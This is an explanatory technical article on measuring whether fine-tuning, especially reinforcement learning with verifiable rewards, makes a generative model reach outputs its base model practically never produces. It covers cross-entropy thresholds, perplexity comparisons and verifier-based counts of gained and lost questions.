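# Measuring whether a fine-tuned generative model stays within, expands or shrinks the support of its base model

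## What it means for a fine-tuned model to leave its base model's support

A generative model is a probability distribution that a computer can sample from. Each run draws one output, such as a paragraph, a program, a picture or a molecule. Developers usually train such a model on a large body of data, then train it further for a narrower purpose. This further training is called fine-tuning. The model before fine-tuning is the base model (or reference model), and the model after it is the fine-tuned model.

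Fine-tuning moves probability from some outputs to others. The fine-tuned model may produce the same outputs as before in new proportions. It may also produce outputs that the base model practically never produced, or stop producing some that the base model did. These cases are hard to tell apart, mostly because the textbook definition of support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability, doesn't distinguish them in the models people use.

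### Fine-tuning on examples and on rewards

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, and the probability of a whole output $y$ in reply to a question $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01.

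Fine-tuning on examples raises the probability of outputs supplied by a person or by a stronger model (the latter is called distillation). These examples need not resemble what the base model would have written. Fine-tuning on rewards instead uses outputs sampled from the model itself. A procedure scores these samples, and training raises the probability of those that scored well.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores outputs with a verifier, a procedure that marks each output as valid or invalid. A verifier for mathematics compares the final answer with a known one, and a verifier for code runs unit tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a recipe that replaced the learned reward model of earlier methods with a verification function.

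An output can pass a verifier and still be invalid. De Santi, Protopapas and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data*, call a verifier strong if it accepts exactly the valid outputs, and weak if it accepts every valid output but also some invalid ones. Most molecule checkers are weak. A mathematics checker is also weak if the reasoning matters, since a wrong argument can reach the right answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked solutions to hard problems by hand for this reason.

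Write $q$ for the base model, $\pi$ for the fine-tuned model and $R(x,y)$ for the verifier's 0 or 1. A common form of the RLVR objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

The second term, defined below, penalizes moving away from the base model, and a large $\beta$ makes this penalty small. Many training recipes omit the term.

Unlike training on examples, reward-based training can't learn directly from a question if none of the model's samples for it ever passes. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) points out that such a question contributes no gradient. Any progress on it has to come from training on other questions. This is why some suspect that RLVR can only change how often the model produces outputs the base model already produces.

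### Support, entropy, KL divergence and pass@k

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D. The base model assigns them probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0), and the fine-tuned model assigns them (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0).

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with non-zero probability, $\mathrm{supp}(p) = \{y : p(y) > 0\}$. In this example, the base model's support is {A, B, C} and the fine-tuned model's is {A, B}. Fine-tuning removed C, and D is in neither model's support.

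Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

In the example, entropy falls from 0.802 to 0.325 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Entropy does not depend on *which* outputs have the probability. The distribution (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9) also has an entropy of 0.325 nats, although it shares no answer with the fine-tuned model.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions output by output:

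$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

In the example, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$ is 0.157 nats. It would be infinite if the fine-tuned model put any probability on D. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$, is infinite because the fine-tuned model no longer gives C any probability.

The KL divergence can be small even when fine-tuning makes a model produce outputs that its base model would almost never produce. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of one output from one in a billion to one in a hundred and scales down all the others. The divergence is about 0.151 nats, slightly less than in the four-answer example, where the model gained no new answer.

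Finally, pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a question passes the verifier. If a single sample passes with probability $s$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-s)^k$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows a programming problem that its model, Codex, solves with probability 0.005 per sample. With $k = 100$ samples, the probability that at least one is correct is 0.39.

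Nobody knows $s$ in practice. One draws $n \geq k$ samples, counts the $c$ that pass, and computes

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the questions. Putting $c/n$ in place of $s$ in the simpler formula gives a biased estimate, and the gap can be large. With one pass in 200 samples, the simple formula puts pass@100 at 0.39, while the unbiased estimator gives 0.5. The second figure is easy to check: a random half of the 200 samples contains the one success half the time.

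### Why exact support is useless for language models

A language model computes a number $z_i$, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A softmax gives every token a positive probability because an exponential is never zero. With three tokens and logits of 10, 0 and −10, the last token still has a probability of about two in a billion. An output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so every finite output, including gibberish, has positive probability (ignoring rounding in the computer's arithmetic). The base model and the fine-tuned model therefore have the same exact support, whatever the fine-tuning did. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLVR cannot add to the exact support, then relaxes the definition because a softmax model's support already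 includes every finite output.

Pre-training also discourages zero probabilities. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains that the training loss for an observed token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Unless a model can identify exactly which continuations are impossible, it gets a lower average loss by giving every continuation a little probability.

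Zero probabilities reappear at the sampling stage. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ and discards the rest. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a document that starts with "Donald". GPT-2 large puts 0.96 on "Trump" as the next word, so top-p sampling at 0.95 removes every other continuation. These zeros come from the sampling rule, so changing $p$ can change which tokens get zero probability.

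Temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, also affects the comparison. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8. Comparing two models therefore also means comparing their sampling settings, and a careless choice of settings can create a spurious difference between the models.

So the useful question is which outputs a model can produce in a practical number of samples. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large $k$, even uniform draws from the vocabulary would produce a correct solution. For one particular text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance per draw is about one in $10^{470}$. The effective support includes only outputs whose probability is above a stated threshold, rather than all outputs with probability above zero, so whether an output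 counts as inside the support depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

For long outputs, it also matters whether one measures the probability of a single text or of all correct texts together. A solution of 1,000 tokens with an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability near $10^{-46}$, but the model may still solve the question on every attempt because an enormous number of slightly different texts are correct. For reasoning tasks, it usually makes more sense to add up the probabilities of all passing outputs for a question and check whether the total clears the threshold. The questions that clear it form the accessible-question set.

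Three terms describe a comparison at the same threshold or sampling budget:

- Expansion: the fine-tuned model reaches an output or question that the base model does not.
- Shrinkage: the base model reaches one that the fine-tuned model does not.
- Preservation: both reach it.

Whether a fine-tuned model counts as preserving, expanding or shrinking its base model's support depends on the number of samples as well as the models. Suppose fine-tuning raises the success rate on a question from 0.00001 to 0.02 per sample. With 256 samples, the base model has a 0.3% chance of at least one success and the fine-tuned model has a 99.4% chance, which looks like expansion. With ten million samples each, both would almost certainly succeed, so the question would count as preservation.

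### Models whose outputs have a density

Diffusion and flow models produce points in a continuous space, such as the pixel values of an image or the atomic coordinates of a molecule. A flow model starts from random noise and moves it along a learned velocity field until it becomes a sample. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise, and has an equivalent description as a flow.

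Any single point in a continuous space has probability zero, so we use a density, which is the probability per unit of volume. For example, a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 0.5 has density 2. The entropy is then an integral instead of a sum, and it can be negative. For this distribution, it is $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.693 nats.

Exact support is hardly more informative here than for text, because the density is positive everywhere if the noise is Gaussian and the velocity field is smooth. *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) obtains a bounded support by cutting off the tails of the noise for the sake of the theory.

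Lee, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery*, use a threshold instead. Their "generable set" contains the points where the model's density is at least $\tau$:

$$\Omega^\tau = \{x : p(x) \geq \tau\}$$

The set can include invalid designs, so growth is worth having only where it covers valid ones.

Unlike a probability threshold, a density threshold depends on the coordinates. Switching from ångströms to nanometres multiplies the density by ten for each coordinate, although the model is the same. Lee and colleagues also define the generable set in a learned representation, where each output becomes a vector of features and the threshold depends on those features. Density is also hard to estimate in high dimensions, which is a large part of the reason for working with samples.

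### Three meanings of "exploration"

Papers on fine-tuning use "exploration" in at least three senses. The sense that corresponds to expansion is reaching outputs that the base model practically never produced. Lee and colleagues aim for this by enlarging the generable set.

Exploration can also mean spreading probability more evenly. In the 2025 paper by De Santi and colleagues, it is the search for the highest-entropy distribution inside the base model's support, so by construction it cannot add outputs from outside that support. The 2026 paper by De Santi and colleagues also maximizes entropy, but requires the distribution to lie in the set that the verifier accepts. With a strong verifier, the best solution is uniform over all valid designs and no longer depends on the base model. The two senses of exploration are harder to separate when a probability threshold replaces exact support,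 because evening out the probability can lift a rare output above the threshold.

Entropy is a poor proxy for the size of a model's support because it can change while the support stays the same. Wu and colleagues give an example with two outputs, of which only the second is correct. Reward reweighting changes their probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), which raises entropy from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. Applying the same reweighting again gives (0.1, 0.9), and entropy falls back to 0.325 nats. Both outputs have nonzero probability throughout.

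Entropy can also change differently depending on whether it is measured over tokens or over final answers. Wu and colleagues compared the language model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, a version trained by RLVR, on five mathematics benchmarks. Average entropy per token rose from 0.18 to 0.29, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.61 to 0.61. The trained model was on average less certain about the next token, but it gave fewer distinct answers.

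In reinforcement learning, exploration traditionally means trying varied outputs *during training*. Song and colleagues call this historical exploration and distinguish it from batch exploration, which aims for varied outputs at test time. One of their methods adds a bonus of $\min(1, 1/\sqrt{N})$ for an answer the model has already given $N$ times to the same question, so the bonus is 0.5 for an answer given four times before. The bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test results.

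According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most exploration methods vary individual tokens or local decisions, so during training a model can write many versions of a solution that all follow the same strategy.

### The dispute, and three ways to measure

Yue and colleagues reported that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions on pass@k when $k$ is large. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported that their RLVR-trained model solved some problems that its base model did not.

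These findings can both be true, even of the same pair of models. A pass@k curve averages over questions, so if a fine-tuned model starts solving five questions and stops solving eight, its curve is lower and doesn't show the five gains. Finding them requires looking at individual questions or outputs, and there are three broad ways to do this.

The most direct way to check for outputs outside the base model's support is to compute how improbable each of the fine-tuned model's outputs is under the base model. This requires the base model's weights, or an interface that returns token probabilities, and it suits language models much better than diffusion models.

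With a verifier, the two models can be compared using samples alone. One draws the same number of outputs from each model, marks them, and lists the questions gained (only the fine-tuned model answered correctly) and lost (only the base model did). This only works for tasks whose outputs a procedure can mark as right or wrong, and finding rare successes takes many samples.

An encoder, a network that turns each output into a vector, lets us compare outputs by position. For example, we can test whether the fine-tuned model's samples fall outside the convex hull of the base model's samples, the smallest convex set that contains them. This requires neither model probabilities nor a definition of a correct answer, but the result depends on the encoder. If the encoder maps a new kind of output to the same place as an old one, the test will miss the difference.

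## Setting a support threshold with cross-entropy

It is easy to compute an output's probability under a base language model, but hard to decide how low that probability must be for the output to count as outside the model's support.

### The cross-entropy score

The cross-entropy score of an output is the negative logarithm of its probability under the base model:

$$S_q(y \mid x) = -\ln q(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

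Here $n$ is the number of tokens. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30 = 4.61 nats. Because the logarithm always increases, a ceiling on the score is the same thing as a floor on the probability:

$$S_q(y \mid x) \leq T \iff q(y \mid x) \geq e^{-T}$$

A cross-entropy threshold of 4.61 nats includes every output with a probability of at least 0.01. There can be at most 100 such outputs, since their probabilities can't add up to more than one. In general, at most $e^T$ outputs have a cross-entropy of $T$ nats or less.

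The name comes from the average. If we draw outputs from the fine-tuned model $\pi$ and average their scores under the base model $q$, we get the cross-entropy of the two distributions, which splits into two familiar parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[S_q(y)] = H(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

In the earlier example with four answers, the cross-entropy is 0.325 + 0.157 = 0.482 nats, while the base model's own samples average 0.802 nats. The fine-tuned model's answers are therefore more probable under the base model, on average, than the base model's answers are, because fine-tuning concentrated probability on the base model's most likely answer.

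The average is therefore a bad test for new outputs, as is the KL divergence. The output that fine-tuning raised from one in a billion to one in a hundred scores 20.7 nats but adds only about 0.2 nats to the average. The share of samples with very high scores is a better measure.

The per-token score is the score divided by the number of tokens. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the per-token score, so 0.3 nats per token is a perplexity of 1.35.

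### Where to put the cutoff

A toy model that writes 100-word texts helps compare the definitions in use. At each position it picks a common word with probability 0.9 or a rare word with probability 0.1, independently of the other positions. A typical text has about ten rare words and a negative log-probability of 32.5 nats, or a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-15}$. The most probable text has no rare words and a negative log-probability of 10.5 nats, or a probability of about one in 38,000.

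The simplest definition of effective support uses an absolute cutoff. In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, Wu and colleagues counted a correct completion as inside the effective support if its probability exceeded a fixed threshold, with $10^{-4}$ as the example. This works for short answers, but in the toy model the effective support is empty because even the most probable text falls below the cutoff. The current version of the paper uses accessible-question sets instead.

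A second definition makes the cutoff relative to the most probable output. Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026), in *MIRO*, a paper on training image generators with several reward scores as inputs, define the effective support as

$$\mathcal{S}_\tau(p) = \{x : p(x) \geq \tau \cdot \sup_y p(y)\}$$

With $\tau = 0.01$, the set contains every output at least a hundredth as probable as the top one. It is never empty, but it can exclude nearly everything the model produces. In the toy model, each rare word divides a text's probability by nine, so the set contains only texts with at most two rare words, which make up 0.2% of the model's samples.

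The relative cutoff also changes with the probability of the top output. Suppose an output keeps a probability of 1% through fine-tuning while the top output goes from 5% to 50%. At $\tau = 0.1$, the cutoff rises from 0.5% to 5%, so the output drops out of the effective support even though the model produces it as often as before.

Tilting a model toward a reward can enlarge this set, although Dufour and colleagues state in *MIRO* that it always shrinks it. In a two-output example from Wu and colleagues, reward reweighting changes the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5). At $\tau = 0.5$, the effective support grows from one output to two, since 0.1 is less than half of 0.9. *MIRO* compares the outputs' rewards but does not account for their initial probabilities. Its argument would hold if the reference model gave all outputs the same density, but then there would be little reason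 to worry about the model's support.

Lee and colleagues also define their generable set by an absolute cutoff, but they apply it to density. The score works the same way for densities, except that it can be negative because a density can exceed one.

The last option is to use the base model's own samples to choose a cutoff $T$ such that 99% of them score $T$ or less. For total scores, this gives the smallest set of outputs that holds 99% of the base model's probability. In the toy model, $T$ is 47.9 nats and the set contains all texts with at most 17 rare words, about $8 \times 10^{18}$ texts. An absolute probability cutoff of $10^{-4}$ can never admit more than 10,000 outputs. Of these definitions, only calibrating on samples gives a usable number for anything longer than a short answer.

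### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts and one set of sampling settings, and use them for both models.
2. Draw outputs from the base model, for example 2,000, and split them at random into two halves.
3. Score the first half under the base model. Set $T$ at the 99th percentile of these scores.
4. Score the second half with the same $T$. About 1% should lie above it. A very different share points to a fault in the pipeline.
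5. Draw outputs from the fine-tuned model, score them under the *base* model, and report the share above $T$ next to the 1% expected by construction.
6. Swap the models. Set a new threshold $T'$ from the fine-tuned model's scores on its own samples, then score the base model's samples under the fine-tuned model.

Some details can spoil the result without any warning. The scoring run has to use exactly the same prompt text as the sampling run, including system messages and formatting. The total should include the token that ends each output. Outputs that hit the length limit are incomplete, so it's better to count them separately. Two inference programs can return slightly different probabilities for the same model, so both sets of samples should be scored with the same one.

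The 1% is also approximate. With 1,000 calibration samples and $T$ at the tenth-highest score, the true share of base outputs above $T$ lies between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten. With 100 samples and $T$ at the highest score, the range is 0.05% to 3%, which is too wide to be very useful.

A single threshold $T$ for all prompts can miss changes on prompts with low scores. Suppose half the prompts are arithmetic, where the base model averages 0.1 nats per token, and half ask for essays, where it averages 0.6. $T$ will fall within the range of the essay scores, so fine-tuning could triple the arithmetic scores without any sample crossing it. The best remedy is a threshold for each prompt, but that takes hundreds of samples per prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average base score before pooling needs fewer samples.

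### Reading the two shares

Suppose 12% of the fine-tuned samples lie above $T$. The fine-tuned model then produces texts in this low-probability region about twelve times as often as the base model does. The base model can still produce texts in this region, since one in a hundred of its own samples falls there.

A stricter threshold supports a stronger claim. If $T$ is the highest score among 10,000 base samples, a new base sample has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it. If 2% of the fine-tuned samples exceed it, fine-tuning has made such samples roughly 200 times as common.

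Even then, the score reduces each output to a single number, so very different outputs can score the same. The base model's high-scoring samples may be garbled text while the fine-tuned model's are elegant proofs, and both can score 50 nats. The base model then produces outputs in the same score range without ever writing such a proof.

Scoring each fine-tuned sample under both models gets around this. The difference between the two scores is $\ln(\pi(y)/q(y))$, the logarithm of how many times more probable fine-tuning made that output. If a set of outputs all became at least $N$ times more probable, then the base model's total probability for the set is at most $1/N$ of the fine-tuned model's. So if 5% of the fine-tuned samples have a ratio of a million or more, the base model produces outputs from that set at most five times in a hundred million samples. (The coverage profile, a tool from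 the theory of fine-tuning, uses the same ratio.)

That is strong evidence of new texts but much weaker evidence of new abilities, because a small change of style is enough to produce it. If fine-tuning shifts each token's log-probability by 0.1 nats on average, the difference over 1,000 tokens is 100 nats, or a factor of about $10^{43}$ in probability.

The reverse test in step 6 has a similar weakness. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the chance of a rare word in the toy model from 0.1 to 0.01 and changes nothing else. Almost all of the fine-tuned model's texts then have at most four rare words, so $T'$ falls at four rare words, and 98% of the base model's texts lie above it. This is right as a statement about texts, because the fine-tuned model would need more than ten million samples to write one with ten rare words. But the score would be the same whether the rare words were synonyms, in which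 case nothing of value disappeared, or the first steps of unusual solutions, in which case a great deal did.

The forward test gives 0% for the same pair of models, against an expected 1%. A share well below 1% means that fine-tuning concentrated the model on texts that were already probable.

### A threshold for correctness is something else

Training methods also use perplexity thresholds, but for a different purpose. *DiPO* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an RLVR method that looks for the perplexity that best separates right answers from wrong ones. It keeps the perplexity and the verifier's mark of each answer from the last two training batches, then picks the threshold that gives the fewest errors when every answer below it is classed as correct and every answer above it as wrong. The method uses the threshold only if most answers below it are right and most above it are wrong,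 with a margin for sampling error.

Li and colleagues compute perplexity under the model in training, so their threshold moves as that model changes. They also found right answers with high perplexity and wrong answers with low perplexity, and they note that perplexity and correctness may not correspond at all early in training. When measuring support, a sample above $T$ is therefore improbable under the base model, but checking whether it is correct still requires a verifier.

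### Total scores and per-token scores

An ordinary reasoning trace of 1,000 tokens at 0.3 nats per token scores 300 nats, which is a probability of $e^{-300}$, or about $10^{-130}$. An absolute probability cutoff low enough to admit this trace would also admit a lot of nonsense. For example, a string of 20 tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 50,000 scores only 216 nats.

Calibrating on samples removes the need to pick such a number by hand, but total scores still depend mostly on response length. Wu and colleagues report that, across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B's responses average 1,426 tokens at 0.18 nats of entropy per token, while DAPO-32B's average 4,989 tokens at 0.29 nats. Multiplying length by entropy gives roughly 260 and 1,450 nats per response, and most of the increase comes from length.

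With ProRL the length effect runs the other way. Its base model writes 10,422 tokens at 0.44 nats, which makes about 4,600 nats. ProRL writes 6,479 tokens at 0.52, or about 3,400. Each of its tokens is less predictable than before, but the total is lower because its answers are shorter. (These are each model's own entropies, so they only indicate the size of a total score. The actual scores would be somewhat lower, because the samples came from a temperature below one.)

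Per-token scores remove most of this effect and are the better default for long outputs, but they have two problems. First, short texts have noisier averages. In the toy model, the 99th percentile is 0.48 nats per token for texts of 100 words and 0.37 for texts of 1,000 words. If the calibration set contains both lengths, the threshold will be too lenient for the long texts. It's safer to set a separate threshold for each of several length bands.

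Second, averaging dilutes a single surprising step. Suppose a trace of 1,000 tokens is ordinary except for one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a billion. Its per-token score rises from 0.30 to 0.32, which no reasonable threshold would catch, yet that token may introduce the one idea that the base model never produces. The total doesn't reveal it either, since totals for ordinary traces of this length can easily vary by 20 nats. To find such steps, one can also record the highest score over any short window, say ten tokens, and calibrate this maximum on base samples in the same way. This check also flags odd names and typing errors, so someone has to read the flagged passages.

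### Temperature and top-p

Because temperature and top-p change which outputs a model produces, Wu and colleagues make these settings part of their definition. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

These common settings can greatly change what a model writes. At a temperature of 0.6, the probability of the toy model's rare word falls from 0.1 to 0.025. The common word's probability is then 0.975, which is above the top-p threshold of 0.95, so the top-p rule removes the rare word. The model used to put a rare word in about one position in ten, but now it writes the same text every time.

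The score can use either the probabilities that the sampler actually draws from or the raw probabilities. With the sampler's probabilities, any output containing a removed token has an infinite score, so a single such token in a trace of thousands would put the whole trace outside the support. The raw score is always finite and usually more informative, and the only condition for the 1% to remain valid is that the calibration samples come from the same sampler as the fine-tuned samples.

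Mismatched sampling settings can put most samples above the threshold even without fine-tuning. If we calibrate the threshold on samples from the toy model at a temperature of 0.6, without top-p, and then draw new samples from the same model at a temperature of 1, about 79% of the new samples land above it.

### Outputs that score too well

An output can have a low score even if the base model almost never writes it. The toy model's most probable text is more than three billion times as probable as a typical one, but the model writes it only once in 38,000 samples because there are so many typical texts. The most probable output often lies outside what information theorists call the typical set, the outputs that make up nearly all samples.

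Repetition is the usual example in real language models. Once a sentence has appeared several times in a row, models tend to give a high probability to another copy. Suppose the first sentence has 20 tokens at 2 nats each, and the following 980 tokens of repetition have 0.01 nats each. The whole text totals 49.8 nats, or 0.05 per token, far below the 0.3 of ordinary text, but the chance of sampling it is about $10^{-22}$. If fine-tuning breaks a model so that it loops, the forward test will place its output well inside the base model's support.

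An image model can assign high likelihood to images it doesn't generate. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of density model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to their training images, yet sampling from them doesn't produce house numbers. The likelihoods are higher partly because the house-number images are smoother and vary less, and smooth images get high densities.

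To fix this, Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed testing whether a batch's average score is close to what the model's own samples would give, so that a batch can fail for scoring too low as well as too high. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divided the likelihood by that of a second model that captures only background statistics. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) showed, in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, that even an exact density can't reliably identify anomalies, because a change of coordinates can change which points have the higher density. This objection doesn't apply to text, because each output has a probability rather than a density.

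Two of these repairs carry over directly. The first is to use the difference between an output's scores under the base and fine-tuned models. This difference is a likelihood ratio, so a preference for repetitive text that both models share largely cancels out. The second is to add a threshold at the low end of the base scores. In the toy model, texts with at most three rare words make up 0.8% of base samples, and 98% of samples after the fine-tuning that makes rare words ten times rarer. The upper threshold alone did not detect this shift, but the lower one shows how large it is.

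### The cost of likelihoods in diffusion and flow models

For a language model, scoring a text takes one pass through the network. A flow model has no such shortcut. To score an image, one has to run the flow backwards from the image $x_1$ to the noise $x_0$ it would have come from, and keep track of how much the velocity field $u$ stretches or compresses space on the way:

$$\ln p_1(x_1) = \ln p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot u(x_t, t)\, dt$$

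The divergence $\nabla \cdot u$ is a sum of one derivative per coordinate. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 coordinates, so computing the sum exactly at 100 time steps takes almost 20 million derivative passes per image. People usually estimate the divergence from random directions instead, which takes as little as one pass per step but adds noise to the score. For diffusion models, the prediction errors at different noise levels also give a bound on the score, but bounds on two scores don't determine which score is higher.

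Even an exact likelihood is hard to use. With so many coordinates, a difference of 0.01 nats in each adds up to almost 2,000 nats, so faint pixel noise can affect the likelihood more than everything a person would notice in the picture. Many image generators also produce a compressed code that a decoder turns into the picture, and the likelihood is then for the code rather than the picture.

Guidance causes the same trouble as temperature does for text. The *MIRO* sampler, for example, combines the velocity for high rewards with the velocity for low rewards:

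$$\hat{v} = (1+\omega)\,v(x_t, c, s^+) - \omega\, v(x_t, c, s^-)$$

Here $c$ is the text prompt, $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the high and low reward targets, and $\omega$ sets the guidance strength. When $\omega$ is above zero, the samples no longer follow the density the model learned for high-reward images. Scores from that density are then usable only if the calibration samples come from a sampler with the same guidance. For most image and molecule models, comparing samples by their position in a latent space takes less compute and is more reliable.

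### A perplexity test on borrowed traces

Wu and colleagues used perplexity to study what RLVR adds and removes. They compared a base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a fine-tuned model, ProRL. They took reasoning traces written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and computed the perplexity of each trace under the base model and under ProRL. They grouped the questions by whether they had been solved by only the base model (lost questions), only ProRL (gained questions), or neither.

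The questions came from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from a larger collection of olympiad problems. Each cell gives the perplexity under the base model, then under ProRL. The two AIME sets have no values for gained questions.

| Questions | Author of the traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.24 → 1.39 | 1.39 → 1.70 | 1.17 → 1.25 |
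| Lost | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 → 2.12 | 1.54 → 1.98 | 1.51 → 1.83 |
| Gained | DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 1.41 → 1.28 |
| Gained | Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – | 1.65 → 1.38 |
| Solved by neither | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.82 → 2.20 | 1.75 → 2.15 | 1.62 → 1.94 |
| Solved by neither | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.76 → 14.91 | 6.05 → 9.76 | 5.98 → 9.55 |

The traces became less probable on every set of lost questions and more probable on the gained ones. Both models score the same text, so differences in length and style between traces can't produce this pattern. The changes add up over a long trace. A rise in perplexity from 1.70 to 2.12 is 0.22 nats per token, which makes a trace of 1,000 tokens about $e^{221}$ times less probable.

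The rise in perplexity on lost questions may not reflect a lost ability to solve them, though, because perplexity rose even more on the questions that neither model solved. A general drift away from the way DeepSeek-R1 and Claude write would explain both rises. If perplexity rose just as much on the questions that both models solved, the rise would be unrelated to losing the ability to solve a question, but the table doesn't include those questions. Drift is a less likely explanation for the fall on gained questions, because it would raise perplexity there too.

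Some of these figures are based on only a few questions. Wu and colleagues' counts for ProRL-1.5B-v1, with 8,192 samples per question, imply three lost and two unsolved questions on AIME 2024, and include three gained questions on Olympiad. If the perplexity test used the same groups, the jump from 8.76 to 14.91 is based on two questions. The groups may differ somewhat, since the counts also include two gained questions on AIME 2025, where the table has no entry.

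A trace's absolute perplexity mostly reflects which model wrote it. On the AIME 2024 questions that neither model solved, the base model, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, gives DeepSeek-R1's traces a perplexity of 1.82 and Claude's 8.76. No single cutoff separates the questions the base model can solve from those it can't. Claude's traces have a perplexity of 1.70 on AIME 2024 questions that the base model solved and 1.65 on Olympiad questions that it didn't.

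Any single long trace has a probability of practically zero, whether the model solves the question every time or never. High perplexity on a solution borrowed from Claude therefore shows only that the model is unlikely to solve the question in Claude's words, not that it can't solve it.

For the gained questions, a more direct test would compute the cross-entropy of ProRL's correct solutions under the base model and compare it with a threshold set from the base model's own attempts at the same questions. If the cross-entropy is far above the threshold, ProRL is producing solutions that the base model hardly ever produces. If it falls within the usual range, each step is ordinary for the base model, and the likelier explanation is that ProRL combines these steps more reliably.

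## Counting gained and lost successes with a verifier

With a verifier, one can compare two models question by question instead of text by text, using the total probability each model assigns to all correct answers to a question.

### From single texts to whole questions

Suppose a question has $10^{45}$ correct solutions, most of them differing only in wording, and each has a probability of $10^{-46}$ under the model. Together they have a probability of 0.1, so the model solves the question once in ten attempts on average.

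Wu and colleagues call this sum the verified-success probability:

$$s_p(x) = \Pr_{y \sim \tilde p(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x,y) = 1]$$

Here $R$ is the verifier's mark, and the tilde means that the answers come from the model with its sampling settings, such as temperature and top-p. The accessible-question set at a threshold $\epsilon$ is then

$$A_\epsilon(p) = \{x : s_p(x) > \epsilon\}$$

In practice, one draws $n$ answers to each question and counts the question as accessible if at least one passes. If a single answer passes with probability $s$, the question is counted with probability $1-(1-s)^n$, so there is no sharp cutoff in $s$. With 1,024 samples, a question with $s = 1/1024$ is counted 63% of the time. This rises to 95% if $s$ is three times higher and falls to about 10% if it is ten times lower. The probability is 50% near $s = 0.69/n$, which is 0.0007 for 1,024 samples and 0.00008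 for 8,192.

Counting which questions a model solves ignores how it solves them. If the base model solves a geometry question sometimes with coordinates and sometimes with similar triangles, and the fine-tuned model solves it only with coordinates, the question still counts as preserved.

### The procedure

1. Choose the questions, the verifier, the number of samples $n$ and the sampling settings, including the token limit. Use the same ones for both models.
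2. Draw $n$ independent answers to every question from each model.
3. Record how many of the $n$ answers pass, rather than only whether any did.
4. Sort the questions into the four cells of a two-by-two table.

Wu and colleagues' counts for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a longer-trained version of ProRL, look like this:

| | Fine-tuned model passes at least once | Fine-tuned model never passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model passes at least once** | Preservation, $P$ = 2,388 | Shrinkage, $S$ = 175 |
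| **Base model never passes** | Expansion, $E$ = 48 | Neither, $O$ = 793 |

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) and *Flat-RLVR* (2026) use the same four categories. *Flat-RLVR* calls the shrinkage questions "forgotten" and the expansion questions "newly solved".

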